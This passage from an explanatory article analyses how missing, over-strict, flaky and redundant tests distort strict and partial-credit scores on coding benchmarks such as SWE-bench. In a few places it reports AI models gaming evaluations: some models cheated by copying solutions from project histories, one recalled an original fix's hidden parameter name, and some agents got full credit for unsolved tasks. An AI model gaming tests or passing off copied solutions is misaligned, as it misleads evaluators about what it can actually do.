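Trae's changes lose 32 tasks with one set of added tests and 83 with the other. The agents' ranking is more stable. Trae drops from first to third of the five with the SWE-ABS tests, but the other four finish in the same order with both sets. These agents date from 2025, and newer agents may make fewer of these mistakes, or different ones.

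SWE-ABS may overturn more changes because its tests are more thorough, or because more of them are unfair. Yu, Cao and colleagues checked their added tests by hand and found that the tests for 53 of the 500 tasks required details specific to the reference fix. They corrected these tests and kept them. Leaving out those 53 tasks reduces the overturned changes from 2,184 to 1,683, still 15% of the total. Li and colleagues checked 66 of their 329 rejections by hand and concluded that all 66 changes were wrong, though elsewhere in the paper they mention one ambiguous case.

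Neither set of tests is likely to be complete. Li and colleagues also ran UTBoost on their ten agents' changes. It overturned 129 of them, only 14 of which were among the 329 that PROBE overturned. Two random samples of those sizes from all the accepted changes would have about 11 in common. The tools seem to find largely different gaps, so a third tool would probably find more.

Harder tasks don't have better tests either. The best agent in the study solved only 45.89% of tasks on SWE-bench Pro, yet on a sample from that benchmark, the SWE-ABS tests lowered scores by 16.5 points on average, compared with 14.6 on SWE-bench Verified. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) also found that some agents in 2026 got full credit for tasks they hadn't really solved.

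### Partial credit after the tests improve

These SWE-bench studies measure the harm from missing tests by how much the strict score falls when tests are added. The effect on partial credit depends on whether an added test is fail-to-pass or pass-to-pass.

PROBE added about five tests to each task it strengthened. Suppose a task had one fail-to-pass test, the median for SWE-bench, and gains five more. One agent's change passes the original test but fails one of the new ones. Its strict score drops from 1 to 0, but its fail-to-pass fraction only from 100% to 83%. A second agent's change fails the original test but passes four of the new ones, so its fraction rises from 0% to 67%. Averaged over the two agents, strict accuracy falls from 50% to 0%, while the fail-to-pass fraction rises from 50% to 75%.

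The added tests make partial credit possible on this task for the first time, so the second agent's gain isn't necessarily a mistake. But the rise from 0 to 67% doesn't show that the agent improved, because its code change is the same.

Trae's mistake in Django has a different effect. Before the issue, `escape()` and `urlize()` used the same format, so a test that checks only the final link would probably pass on the unfixed code, making it a pass-to-pass test. The fail-to-pass fraction excludes such tests, so Trae's change would still score 100%. SWE-EVO's Fix Rate is 0 if any pass-to-pass test fails, so it would drop from 1 to 0. If the new test were pooled with the median task's 1 fail-to-pass and 51 pass-to-pass tests, the change would pass 52 of 53 and score 98%.

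Running all of a project's tests, as Wang, Pradel and Liu did, mostly adds tests of this second kind. The extra tests would therefore barely affect a fail-to-pass fraction, even for the 7.8% of accepted changes that the full run shows to be faulty, whereas each of those changes would score zero under the Fix Rate.

How researchers select new tests also affects what a given share means. EvalPlus keeps any valid input, including many that almost every program handles, whereas PROBE keeps a test only if it catches at least one faulty version that passed the original suite. Passing 80% of PROBE's added tests is therefore probably harder than passing 80% of EvalPlus's, even on equally difficult tasks.

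## What do wrong or over-strict tests do to each score?

A bad test can fail a correct program (a false failure), whereas missing tests make programs look better than they are. False failures happen when the expected output is wrong, when the test checks for something that isn't in the task description, or when its result changes from run to run. One false failure lowers a strict score from 1 to 0, but it usually lowers the share of tests passed by less.

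### When the expected answer is wrong

MBPP is a set of a few hundred short Python problems. One of them asks for a function that checks whether all the dictionaries in a list are empty. Lozhkov, Li and colleagues (2024), in *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2*, which introduces the StarCoder2 code models, print three tests for it and mark this one as wrong:

```python
assert empty_dit([{1,2},{},{}]) == True
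```

The first item in the list isn't empty, so a sensible program returns False and fails the test, which expects True. It passes the other two tests, which contain only empty dictionaries, so its share is 67% and its strict score is 0. A program that always returns True passes all three tests. Both scores are therefore higher for a program that ignores its input than for one that does the task correctly.

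This test may not be wrong, though. Python treats `{1,2}` as a set, not a dictionary, so a program that looks only at dictionaries would return True. Lozhkov and colleagues use this literal reading themselves when they argue that `[{}, {}, [1]]` should give True. The test accepts only one of the two readings that the task description supports.

EvalPlus, which extended MBPP as well as HumanEval, kept 399 of the 427 problems in MBPP's own cleaned-up version and left out the rest as badly formed or noisy.

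### When the test demands something the task never stated

Developers wrote SWE-bench's tests to check their own fixes, so a different but correct fix can fail them. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives an example from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The issue is a request for diagrams that show the types of a program's variables. The reference fix adds a function called `get_annotation`, and the hidden tests import it by that name, which doesn't appear in the issue. If a correct change uses any other name, Python can't load the test file and every test in it fails. Jimenez and colleagues tried to filter out tasks like this when they built SWE-bench, but this one remained.

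Other tests accept only one of several equally good values. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) describes a Django task that involves restoring a login form's limit on username length. The web page is the same whether a program stores the limit as the number 255 or as the text "255", but the test accepts only the number.

Some tests contradict the task. In another pylint task, the issue specifies by name the standard folder for storing program data, but the test requires the folder for temporary cache files. None of the 30 best submissions to SWE-bench Verified that Aggarwal and Hu studied solves it. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports a smaller contradiction in SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench, where a task description specifies one space but the hidden test requires two.

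Tests can also cover features that the issue leaves out. One pull request to the mathematics library SymPy fixed three problems with the same function. The SWE-bench task describes only one of them, but its tests check all three. According to OpenAI, models often fix the described problem but fail the tests for the other two.

### When the result changes from run to run

Suppose each test has a small probability e of failing for reasons unrelated to the program. A perfect program's expected share is then 1 − e, but if the failures are independent, its chance of passing all n tests is (1 − e)ⁿ. With e at 0.1% and 121 tests, about the average for a SWE-bench task, the expected share is 99.9% and the expected strict score is 88.6%.

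The damage seems smaller in practice. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (Ding, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reran each of 1,929 old SWE-bench Verified results from a self-improving coding agent six times. Only 23 of the old verdicts (1.2%) disagreed with all six reruns, and 7 of those disagreements disappeared on another machine. The reruns didn't change which version of the agent was best.

Correct programs can also fail because of the grading setup. Some graders block internet access to stop agents from downloading the solution, and supply only the outside libraries that the reference fix needs. Ding and colleagues reconstructed such a setup for Go tasks where the reference fix changes a library version. It rejected 6 of 15 changes that had passed the normal grader, and all 6 passed again once they had the libraries they needed. The researchers picked these tasks because they expected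 this problem, so 6 in 15 is not an estimate of how common it is. When a missing library stops a program from building, none of its tests can pass, so it scores zero even with partial credit.

### How high can a perfect model score?

Suppose a proportion b of tasks has one bad test among n, and every correct program fails it. On those tasks, a perfect model has a strict score of 0 and a share of (n − 1)/n. On the rest it scores 1 either way. Its best possible results are

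$$\text{strict accuracy} = 1-b \qquad\qquad \text{test-case average} = (1-b) + b\,\frac{n-1}{n} = 1-\frac{b}{n}$$

With b = 0.3 and n = 10, the caps are 70% and 97%. The strict score makes a perfect model look as if it can't do almost a third of the tasks, whereas the test-case average is only 3 points too low. This is a good argument for partial credit, but it depends heavily on the number of tests:

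| Tests per task | Cap on strict accuracy | Cap on test-case average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | 70% | 85% |
| 10 | 70% | 97% |
| 50 | 70% | 99.4% |

The median SWE-bench task has one fail-to-pass test, so on a typical task, scoring by the fail-to-pass fraction doesn't reduce the effect of a bad test. The formula also assumes that a bad test fails alone, but in the pylint example, one unstated name makes a whole file of tests fail.

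A bad test lowers a correct program's share only a little because any single failed test does, including one that exposes a real fault. Suppose a suite has ten tests, one of them bad. A correct program passes the other nine. A second program happens to produce the output the bad test requires but fails another test because it crashes on an empty list, so it also passes nine. Both have a share of 90%, and the share alone doesn't show which one works.

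An average of 97% across a whole benchmark could likewise come from a perfect model on the flawed benchmark above, or from a model whose programs fail one test in ten on 30% of the tasks in a benchmark with no bad tests.

When comparing models, partial credit does have the advantage that bad tests can leave the gap between scores unchanged. Suppose a weaker model makes a real mistake on 10% of tasks, equally often on tasks with and without a bad test, and each mistake fails one further test out of ten. With sound tests, strict accuracy would put it 10 points behind the perfect model. With the bad tests, the perfect model scores 70% and the weaker one 63%, so the gap shrinks to 7 points, because a mistake on a task that already counts as failed doesn't lower the score further. The test-case averages are 97% and 96%, and that 1-point gap, though very small, is the same with or without the bad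 tests.

Removing the bad tests is better than choosing a score that tolerates them. Removing them matters even more if a benchmark gives hard tests extra weight, because a test that correct programs fail will look hard.

### What did OpenAI's audits find?

In 2024, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 SWE-bench problems and kept 500 for SWE-bench Verified. In February 2026, it published an audit of 138 of those 500, which it had chosen because its o3 model didn't solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they reported.

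OpenAI found that at least 59.4% of the 138 problems had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions. The tests for 35.5% enforced details of one specific solution, and those for 18.8% checked features the description didn't mention. The other 5.1% had assorted flaws.

The 59.4% applies only to the audited tasks, which were the ones most likely to have bad tests. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of SWE-bench Verified. Even if the tests for the 362 unaudited problems were all fine, a perfect model's strict accuracy would be about 84% if it failed all 82.

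But a real model may not fail them all. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One was a Django task whose tests require an `edit_only` parameter that the description doesn't ask for. The model's reasoning included the parameter's name and roughly which Django version introduced it. An over-strict test can therefore favour a model that recalls the original fix over one that works out a different correct fix, and partial credit doesn't remove that advantage.

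OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but withdrew that recommendation in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter had flagged 286 of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated each one, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the 731). Human engineers, five to a task, judged 249 (34.1%) to be broken. OpenAI puts the overall share at about 30%.

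In that 30%, OpenAI counts tasks where over-strict tests, missing requirements or misleading descriptions can make correct programs fail, but also tasks whose weak tests let incomplete programs pass. Weak tests were the main problem in 4.1% of the benchmark according to the agent review, and in 9.4% according to the engineers. Subtracting these tasks leaves about 23% to 25% where the main problem can make correct programs fail. The estimate is rough because one task can have several problems and the detailed reviews didn't cover the 445 tasks that the filter had let through.

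If every correct program failed those tasks, a perfect model would score at most about 77%. But the best models had already reached 80.3%. Some of them may have guessed or remembered what the tests required. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks AI models, dropped the benchmark after finding that some models had cheated by copying solutions from the projects' histories.

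The replacement, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks, and the strongest systems now solve almost all of the remaining tasks. Some of the 480 tasks had weak tests, so that figure isn't a count of false failures either.

Bad tests also affect the data used to train coding agents. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) audits 2,265 tasks from SWE-Gym, a training set in the style of SWE-bench. It counts a false failure only if the tests reject an actual alternative fix. AI models decide whether that fix is correct, so some verdicts may be mistaken. The audit found a rejected fix that was judged correct for 1,091 tasks (48%), and both model families it used agreed on 963 of them. The researchers tried to repair tasks by adding the missing requirement to the description without giving away the solution, but only 184 of 588 attempts passed their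 checks.

### Can AI models find over-strict tests?

Aggarwal and Hu looked for over-strict tests without running any code. They gave two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, the task description and the tests, but not the reference fix. Each model had to imagine competent developers who had seen neither the tests nor the original fix, and judge whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. It then scored the task from 1 (the tests check what the task describes) to 4 (they check how the fix was written). A task counted as over-strict only if both models scored it 3 or higher.

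On 206 tasks with known answers, this method caught 89% of the over-strict tasks and wrongly flagged 4% of the fair ones. Those tasks were fairly clear cases, so the method may do worse on borderline ones. It flagged 117 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified (23%) and 258 of the 731 in SWE-bench Pro (35%). The top 30 submissions to SWE-bench Verified solved 31% of the flagged tasks on average, compared with 88% of the rest.

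Flagged tasks could simply be harder, so Aggarwal and Hu also ran the code. Claude Opus 5.5 loosened the tests for the flagged tasks. The new tests still had to reject the unfixed code and accept both the reference fix and the changes that had passed before. The researchers then regraded 2,186 failed changes that had broken no pass-to-pass test, and 61% now passed.

Loosening any test will let more programs through, so they also forced the model to loosen tests on tasks that neither judge had flagged. On those tasks, 29% of the code changes that had failed before then passed. When the model got the same instructions for both groups, without the judges' comments, and could leave the tests alone, 49% passed on flagged tasks and 0% on the others. That 0% is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model that declined to loosen any tests on the unflagged tasks was also one of the two judges.

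The next table shows how some submissions would move if all these newly passing changes counted as solved.

| Submission | Tasks solved | With loosened tests | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonar with Claude Opus 4.5 | 396 | 437 | 1 to 3 |
| live-SWE-agent with Claude Opus 4.5 | 396 | 434 | 1 to 4 |
| Trae with Doubao-Seed-Code | 394 | 439 | 3 to 1 |
| Atlassian Rovo Dev | 384 | 438 | 6 to 2 |
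| mini-SWE-agent with GPT-5.2 | 359 | 419 | 23 to 14 |

Each of the 30 submissions gains between 33 and 60 tasks, and 28 of them change rank. The new order of the top four means little, since only five tasks separate them.

Aggarwal and Hu call these gains upper bounds, because some of the changes that now pass may be wrong. For example, the loosened test for the pylint folder task would also accept `/tmp/pylint`, a location the issue gives no reason to use.

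Trae's score rises from 78.8% to 87.8% with these looser tests, but the same submission falls to 62.2% with the tests that SWE-ABS added to catch wrong fixes. Correcting only the over-strict tests, or only the weak ones, would move the score in just one direction, so a fair score needs both corrections.

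## What happens when many tests check the same thing?

Fair tests can still distort the share of tests passed if several of them check the same behaviour. Suppose a suite has ten tests, seven for one behaviour and one for each of three others. A program that gets only the first behaviour wrong scores 30%, and a program that gets only one of the others wrong scores 90%. Each program has one fault, so the 60-point gap comes entirely from the uneven number of tests per behaviour. Both programs have a strict score of 0, and they still would if the suite had one test per behaviour.

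The uneven spread of tests would make sense if the first behaviour mattered seven times as much as each of the others. But generating tests at random doesn't account for how much each behaviour matters.

### Why results in a suite move together

Some faults affect the whole program. If the main function uses a maths library that the program never imports, Python raises an error whenever the function runs, so every test fails until the one-line import is added.

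Tests also overlap when their inputs take the same path through the code. Suppose a function calculates postage, which is free for orders over 100 euros, and a test generator picks order values at random from 1 to 10,000. About 99% of the tests then check free postage, so a program that never charges postage scores about 99%, and one whose only mistake is charging for large orders scores about 1%.

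Language models also write repetitive tests. *MIST-RL* (2026) describes a pilot study in which a model wrote 20 tests for each HumanEval+ problem. The researchers scored the tests by how many deliberately planted faults they caught. The best quarter of the tests, typically the first five, accounted for over 85% of the full suite's score. About 60% of the later assertions checked branches of the code where earlier tests had already caught every planted fault.

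### What would independent tests predict?

Two tests are independent if the result of one gives no information about the result of the other. If a program passes each of n independent tests with probability q, the probabilities multiply:

$$P(\text{all } n \text{ tests pass}) = q^n$$

If a program passes each test independently with probability q = 0.9, it passes all of 10 tests 35% of the time, but all of 100 tests only 0.003% of the time. If the tests are exact copies, it passes all of them with probability q, however many there are. Real suites usually fall between these two cases.

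On APPS, GPT-Neo passed 14.68% of the tests on introductory problems, and the average suite in the test half of the benchmark has 21.2 tests. Independent tests would give a strict accuracy of

$$0.1468^{21.2} \approx 2 \times 10^{-18}$$

or about 2 in a billion billion. The strict accuracy that Hendrycks and colleagues observed was 3.90%.

Both overlapping tests and differences in problem difficulty contribute to this gap. Suppose no tests overlapped, but a model always passed every test on the easiest 4% of problems and passed 11% of the tests on the rest. It would pass about 15% of tests on average and have a strict accuracy of 4%, almost the same as GPT-Neo's real scores.

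The number of tests in each suite also matters, since a program is much more likely to pass two independent tests than to pass 21. The table below shows the formula's results for all 5,000 test problems, with GPT-Neo's overall average of 10.15% as q. The calculation assumes that the passes Hendrycks and colleagues checked by hand came from the same run as the main results.

| Tests in the suite | Problems | Passes predicted by independence | Actual passes |
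|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 890 | 9 | 12 |
| 3 | 765 | 1 | 6 |
| 4 or more | 3,345 | Fewer than 1 | 38 |

For the two-test problems, assuming that tests pass independently gives an estimate fairly close to the actual number, though GPT-Neo's average on those problems alone may differ from 10.15%. Most of the gap comes from suites with four or more tests, where differences in difficulty and overlap between tests must account for nearly all the passes.

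### How to separate difficulty from overlap

The published averages can't show how much of the gap comes from each cause. A researcher would need item-level data, meaning the result of every test on many programs for the same problem. The calculation has three steps:

1. For each problem, find how often each test passes.
2. Multiply those rates to get the strict accuracy that independent tests would give on that problem, then average over problems.
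3. Compare this prediction with the actual strict accuracy.

For example, suppose a benchmark has two problems with ten tests each, and a model writes 100 programs for each problem. Every test passes 90% of the time on the easy problem and 10% of the time on the hard one, so the overall average is 50%. If each test passed independently at that average rate, a program would pass all ten about 0.1% of the time (0.5¹⁰). Calculated separately, the rate is 35% for the easy problem (0.9¹⁰) and almost zero for the hard one, which averages to 17.4%. The difference in difficulty therefore explains the rise from 0.1% to 17.4%.

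If 80 programs for the easy problem and 5 for the hard one actually pass every test, the strict accuracy is 42.5%. The remaining 25 points come from tests that pass and fail together on the same problem. These include duplicate tests and different tests that all depend on the program using the right method.

### The effective number of tests

Survey researchers face the same problem when they interview several people from one household, whose answers tend to be alike. Their standard correction also works for tests. Let r be the average correlation between pairs of tests, measured over many programs for the same task. A correlation of 0 means that two tests' results are unrelated, and 1 means that they always agree. If each result has variance v, the variance of the share over n tests is

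$$\frac{v}{n}\,\bigl(1 + (n-1)\,r\bigr)$$

With m independent tests, it would be v/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of tests:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\,r}$$

With 20 tests and r at 0.8, this is 20 / 16.2, or about 1.2. The 20 results measure how good the programs are about as precisely as 1.2 independent results would. Adding more tests of the same kind hardly helps:

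| Tests | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3.6 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 20 | 6.9 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 2.0 | 1.2 |

However many tests there are, the effective number never exceeds 1/r.

In the suite with seven tests for one behaviour, suppose the four behaviours fail independently and equally often. The seven tests always pass or fail together, so 21 of the 45 pairs of tests have a correlation of 1 and the rest have 0. The average correlation is 0.47, which gives an effective number of 1.9. That is less than the number of behaviours because one behaviour determines 70% of the share. Deleting six of the seven duplicate tests would raise the effective number to 4.

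In *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use the effective number to explain why random tests stop catching new errors. They collected 1,840 contest problems, with an average of about 37 wrong human submissions each. As they added random inputs, the share of wrong programs caught rose quickly and then levelled off. On problems from AtCoder, a Japanese contest site, 100 random tests per problem caught 82.85% of wrong programs, while 50 tests based on people's correct and failed solutions caught 93.81%.

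They also propose an approximate upper limit on the proportion of wrong programs that a suite can catch. If a single test catches an error with probability p, the limit is

$$1 - (1-p)^{n_{\text{eff}}}$$

This limit can be too low, because the effective number describes the precision of an average, not the chance of passing every test. Suppose each behaviour in the ten-test suite fails 10% of the time. The formula gives a limit of 1 − 0.9^1.9, or 18%. But a program fails the suite if any of the four behaviours fails, which happens 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%, of the time. The effective number is therefore a poor guide to how strict a suite is, though it is useful for judging the share.

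The value of r also depends on the programs being tested. Ma and colleagues found that AI models' errors cluster much more tightly than people's, so a suite's effective number of tests may be lower for AI-written programs than for human-written ones.

### Error bars should count tasks

An error bar based on the number of tests is too narrow when tests overlap, because it assumes they are independent. The 1,000 introductory problems in APPS would have about 21,200 tests if each had the dataset's average number. Treating each test as a separate observation gives GPT-Neo's score of 14.68% a 95% margin of error of about ±0.5 percentage points.

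The better method is to compute the share of tests passed for each task and treat each share as a single observation. With P tasks, the standard error is the standard deviation of those shares divided by √P, and the 95% margin is about twice that. The tests within a task can then overlap in any way without making the margin too narrow.

Hendrycks and colleagues don't give the standard deviation of the shares, but the averages they report put upper and lower limits on it. It would be largest if every program passed either all its tests or none, and smallest if all the programs that failed at least one test had the same share. The correct margin is therefore between ±1.1 and ±2.2 points, roughly two to five times the margin based on tests.

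Pooled pass rates need a different calculation, because tasks with more tests count for more. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, which for a large number of tests n are approximately

$$\text{SE} \approx \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{\text{tasks}}\Bigl(\,\sum_{\text{tests in the task}} (s - \bar{s})\Bigr)^2}$$

Here s is 1 for a passed test and 0 for a failed one, and s̄ is the pooled pass rate. The formula adds up the deviations from s̄ within each task before squaring them. If ten tests in a task differ from s̄ by the same amount d in the same direction, they contribute 100d² to the sum, whereas squaring each deviation separately would give 10d².

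The correction can be large. When Miller applied it to DROP, a reading benchmark with several questions about each passage, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34. Removing about nine-tenths of the questions would have the same effect.

Miller recommends comparing two models by subtracting their scores on each task and computing the error bar from the differences. The same tasks tend to be hard for different models, so subtraction removes much of the variation they share. If two models' scores vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5, pairing them by task halves the variance of the difference. Lewis compares agent configurations this way, using one difference in fail-to-pass fraction per task.

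### Tasks from the same repository can overlap too

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from only 12 repositories, so the tasks may not be independent either. *Kozuchi Agent* (2026) reports an agent that resolved 74.8% of the tasks. The 95% interval is 70.8% to 78.4% if every task is treated as independent. Repeatedly drawing whole repositories at random and recomputing the score gives a wider interval, 67.0% to 79.8%.

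The narrower interval is reasonable for a claim about more tasks from the same mix of projects, but a claim about software projects in general requires the wider one. Even the wider interval may be too narrow, since Django alone supplies 46.2% of the tasks.

In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) measured the overlap between tasks directly, using the strict results of 129 agents on SWE-bench Verified. The median correlation between tasks from the same repository was only 0.034, and it fell to 0.012 after Qiu adjusted for task difficulty. Much of the similarity between tasks from one repository is therefore similarity in difficulty.

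Even a small correlation between tasks matters when many of them come from one repository. Qiu found that scores on 40 tasks from two repositories varied 1.25 times as much as scores on 40 random tasks, so they were about as precise as scores on 26 random tasks.

Correlations can be very high when questions are near-copies. On GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that creates many variants of each school maths question, the correlation between variants of the same question was about 0.74. By the effective-number formula, ten such variants count as about 1.3 independent questions.

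Drawing whole repositories at random fails when there are very few of them. A 95% interval should contain the true score 95% of the time, but Qiu found that intervals made this way contained it 91% of the time with eight repositories, 53% with two and never with one. With one repository, every draw is the same, so the draws show no variation between projects. Qiu instead estimates the correlation from earlier agents' public results and widens the ordinary interval to match. When the tasks came from only a few repositories, these wider intervals contained the true score 94–95% of the time.

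*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against using the standard formulas with fewer than a few hundred observations, even if the tasks are independent. It finds that the formulas also fail on small benchmarks with grouped questions. SWE-EVO has only 48 tasks, which is too few by this standard no matter how many thousands of tests they contain.

Lewis's results show that a conclusion can depend on whether the analysis counts tasks or repositories. On 169 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, changing the agent software's configuration raised the average fail-to-pass fraction from 28% to 49% and the number of complete solutions from 43 to 72. When each task counted as one observation, both improvements were very unlikely to be due to chance. Lewis then averaged the differences within each repository and counted each repository as one observation. After a correction for running several statistical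 tests, the improvement in the fail-to-pass fraction was still significant, but the improvement in complete solutions was not.

### How many tests can a suite lose?

One way to measure overlap is to delete tests and see what the remaining ones miss. *HARDTESTGEN* (2025) does this for 500 AtCoder problems. Removing a random 60% of the official tests lowered their precision (the proportion of accepted programs that are correct) by 0.63%. The same cut to the paper's generated tests lowered precision by 5.94%, which suggests that the generated tests overlap less.

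The paper argues that some overlap is acceptable because grading is fast. Its grader stops at the first failed test and takes an average of 5.1 seconds per program. This argument works only for the strict score, because the share of tests passed depends on every test, including the redundant ones.

A more careful method chooses which tests to keep. EvalPlus, which expanded HumanEval to 764 tests per problem, can also shrink the suite this way. Liu and colleagues first list what the large suite achieves, such as the branches of code it runs or the wrong programs it catches. A greedy algorithm then repeatedly picks the test that covers the most items not yet covered, until every item on the list is covered.

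They tried three kinds of list, separately and together. The table shows GPT-4's strict accuracy with each resulting suite.

| Suite | Tests per problem | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Original HumanEval | 9.6 | 88.4% |
| Keeps every branch that the full suite runs | 11.3 | 86.0% |
| Keeps every planted fault that it catches | 11.4 | 82.9% |
| Keeps every wrong AI program that it catches | 13.8 | 78.7% |
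| Keeps all three | 16.1 | 78.0% |
| Full HumanEval+ | 764.1 | 76.2% |

The combined suite is 47 times smaller than the full one, yet only three of GPT-4's programs pass it and fail the full suite. Liu and colleagues chose the tests without using GPT-4's programs, to keep the comparison fair. Choosing tests that run the same branches was a poor way to catch the same errors, because a test can run a faulty line without exposing the fault.

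The counts include the original HumanEval tests, so about 6.5 added tests per problem catch nearly all the faulty code that the other 750 or so catch. But EvalPlus keeps the original tests even if they duplicate each other, and its selection rule minimises the number of tests rather than weighting each behaviour equally.

Removing tests can never lower the strict score, but it can raise or lower the share of tests passed, as adding tests can. Suppose two programs have one fault each, and in a suite of 764 tests the first fails 5 and the second fails 600. They score 99% and 21%. If a reduced suite of 16 tests keeps one of the 5 tests the first program fails and four of the 600 the second fails, they score 94% and 75%. The new scores are probably more accurate, since each program has only one fault.

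### Using a matrix to find repeated errors

A test can also be redundant without duplicating any other single test, if several other tests combined already provide the same information. In *How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough?*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025) look for such tests by arranging results in a matrix, with a row for each wrong program and a column for each test. An entry is 1 if the program fails the test and 0 if it passes.

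The rank of the matrix is the largest number of columns of which none is a sum of multiples of the others. This is the paper's small example, with the share of tests passed added for three possible suites:

| Wrong program | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 | Share, all tests | Share, tests 1, 2, 4 | Share, tests 1, 3, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 50% | 67% | 33% |
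| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 75% | 67% | 67% |

Column 3 is the sum of columns 1 and 2, so the rank is 3. Tests 1, 2 and 4 are enough to catch all four programs and to distinguish every failure pattern. Programs B and C have the same pattern, so these tests can't tell them apart.

A suite chosen this way keeps the strict score of every program in the matrix. If a program passes all the chosen tests, its row has only zeros in those columns. Each discarded column is a sum of multiples of the chosen ones, so the row has zeros there too, which means the program also passed the discarded tests. A new program with a different failure pattern could still pass every chosen test but fail a discarded one.

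The share, however, depends on which tests are chosen. Tests 1, 3 and 4 are also sufficient, but they give program A half the share of the others, while tests 1, 2 and 4 give all four programs the same share. The rank gives a sufficient number of tests but doesn't determine which ones to choose. Fewer may be enough for the strict score alone, since tests 3 and 4 together catch all four programs.

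Rank can also greatly overstate how much independent evidence a suite provides. Two tests that agree on 999 of 1,000 wrong programs can still add two to the rank, even though their correlation is almost 1. In the paper's data, most problems have a rank below 20, but their effective number of tests could be much lower.

Luo and colleagues use the matrix mainly to select wrong programs, not tests. They want a compact collection for judging tools that generate tests, and thousands of programs with the same common error would make a weak tool look good. Their algorithm, WrongSelect, works as follows:

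1. It drops problems with a test that every wrong program fails, then programs that fail more than 80% of the tests. It also drops problems whose remaining matrix has a rank below 5.
2. It picks a random set of programs whose rows are independent, with as many programs as the rank.
3. It swaps programs in and out to reduce the average overlap. For two programs, the overlap is the number of tests that both fail divided by the number that at least one fails.
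4. It repeats the search from many random starting sets and keeps the best result.

In the example, programs A and B both fail test 3, and between them they fail three tests, so their overlap is 1/3. Programs A and D share no failed tests, so their overlap is 0.

The final benchmark has 9,347 wrong programs for 877 problems, less than 2% of the submissions the researchers started with. On 100 of the problems, one method of generating tests caught nearly all the wrong programs in the full collection, but only just over half of the selected ones. Removing repeated errors contributes to this drop, but so does the first step, which removes the programs that are easiest to catch.

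Ma and colleagues use a simpler measure, the diversity ratio. They count the different failure patterns in the columns, ignoring tests that every program passes, and divide by the number of tests. All four columns in the example differ, so the diversity ratio is 100% even though the rank is only 3.

On 101 AtCoder problems, 40 tests from LiveCodeBench had a diversity ratio of 53.56% and caught 78.85% of the wrong programs, while 40 of Ma and colleagues' own tests had a ratio of 96.69% and caught 93.44%. But diversity alone doesn't determine how many wrong programs a suite catches. In another of their comparisons, EvalPlus and simple random generation both had diversity ratios of about 79%, yet EvalPlus caught 71% of the wrong programs and random generation caught 81%.

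## How can harder tests be made to count for more?

Instead of counting every test equally, a benchmark can choose how much weight each one gets. If test k has weight $w_k$, and $s_k$ is 1 when the program passes it and 0 when it fails, the weighted share is

$$\text{weighted share} = \frac{w_1 s_1 + w_2 s_2 + \dots + w_C s_C}{w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_C}$$

Equal weights give the ordinary share of tests passed. With any positive weights, a program still scores 1 if it passes every test and 0 if it passes none, and the strict score stays the same.

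Positive weights can change which of two programs scores higher only if each program passes a test that the other fails. If one program passes every test that the other passes and at least one more, it scores higher whatever the weights.

### Weights by kind of test

In *X-Coder*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) train models on artificial contest problems and describe two ways to weight the tests. The first gives a nominal (ordinary) test a weight of 1, a complex one 2, a boundary test 3 and a stress test 4. Boundary tests use extreme inputs such as an empty list, and stress tests put a heavy load on the program. The second, which they adopted, divides the tests into four equal groups by the size of their input files, with weights from 1 for the smallest files to 4 for the largest.

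Suppose a suite has six nominal tests, two complex ones, one boundary test and one stress test. When the tests are weighted by kind, their weights add up to 17. A program that passes only the nominal tests scores 6/17, or 35%, compared with 60% when all tests count equally.

The two schemes can rank the same programs in opposite orders. In the earlier task of dividing numbers into two groups with equal totals, the nearly finished program failed only on the empty list, and the greedy program failed only on 3, 3, 2, 2, 2. Weighting by kind gives the empty list a weight of 3 as a boundary test and the other list a weight of at most 2 as a complex test, so the nearly finished program loses more. Weighting by size gives the empty list a weight of 1 and the five-number list a weight of 4, so the greedy program loses more.

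Weighting tests by input size ranks the two programs better here, because the greedy program needs a new method and the other needs a small fix. The greedy program's failure on the longest list is also related to length, since it gets every list of fewer than five numbers right. But long inputs aren't always hard. For example, the greedy program correctly handles a list of a million 1s.

Wu and colleagues use the weights only to choose a solution for each artificial problem, not in the training reward. AI models write several candidate solutions, and a majority vote among the candidates' outputs sets the expected answer for each test. The researchers then pick the candidate with the highest weighted score on half of the tests. The strict version of the procedure discards the problem if that candidate doesn't also have the best unweighted score on the other half.

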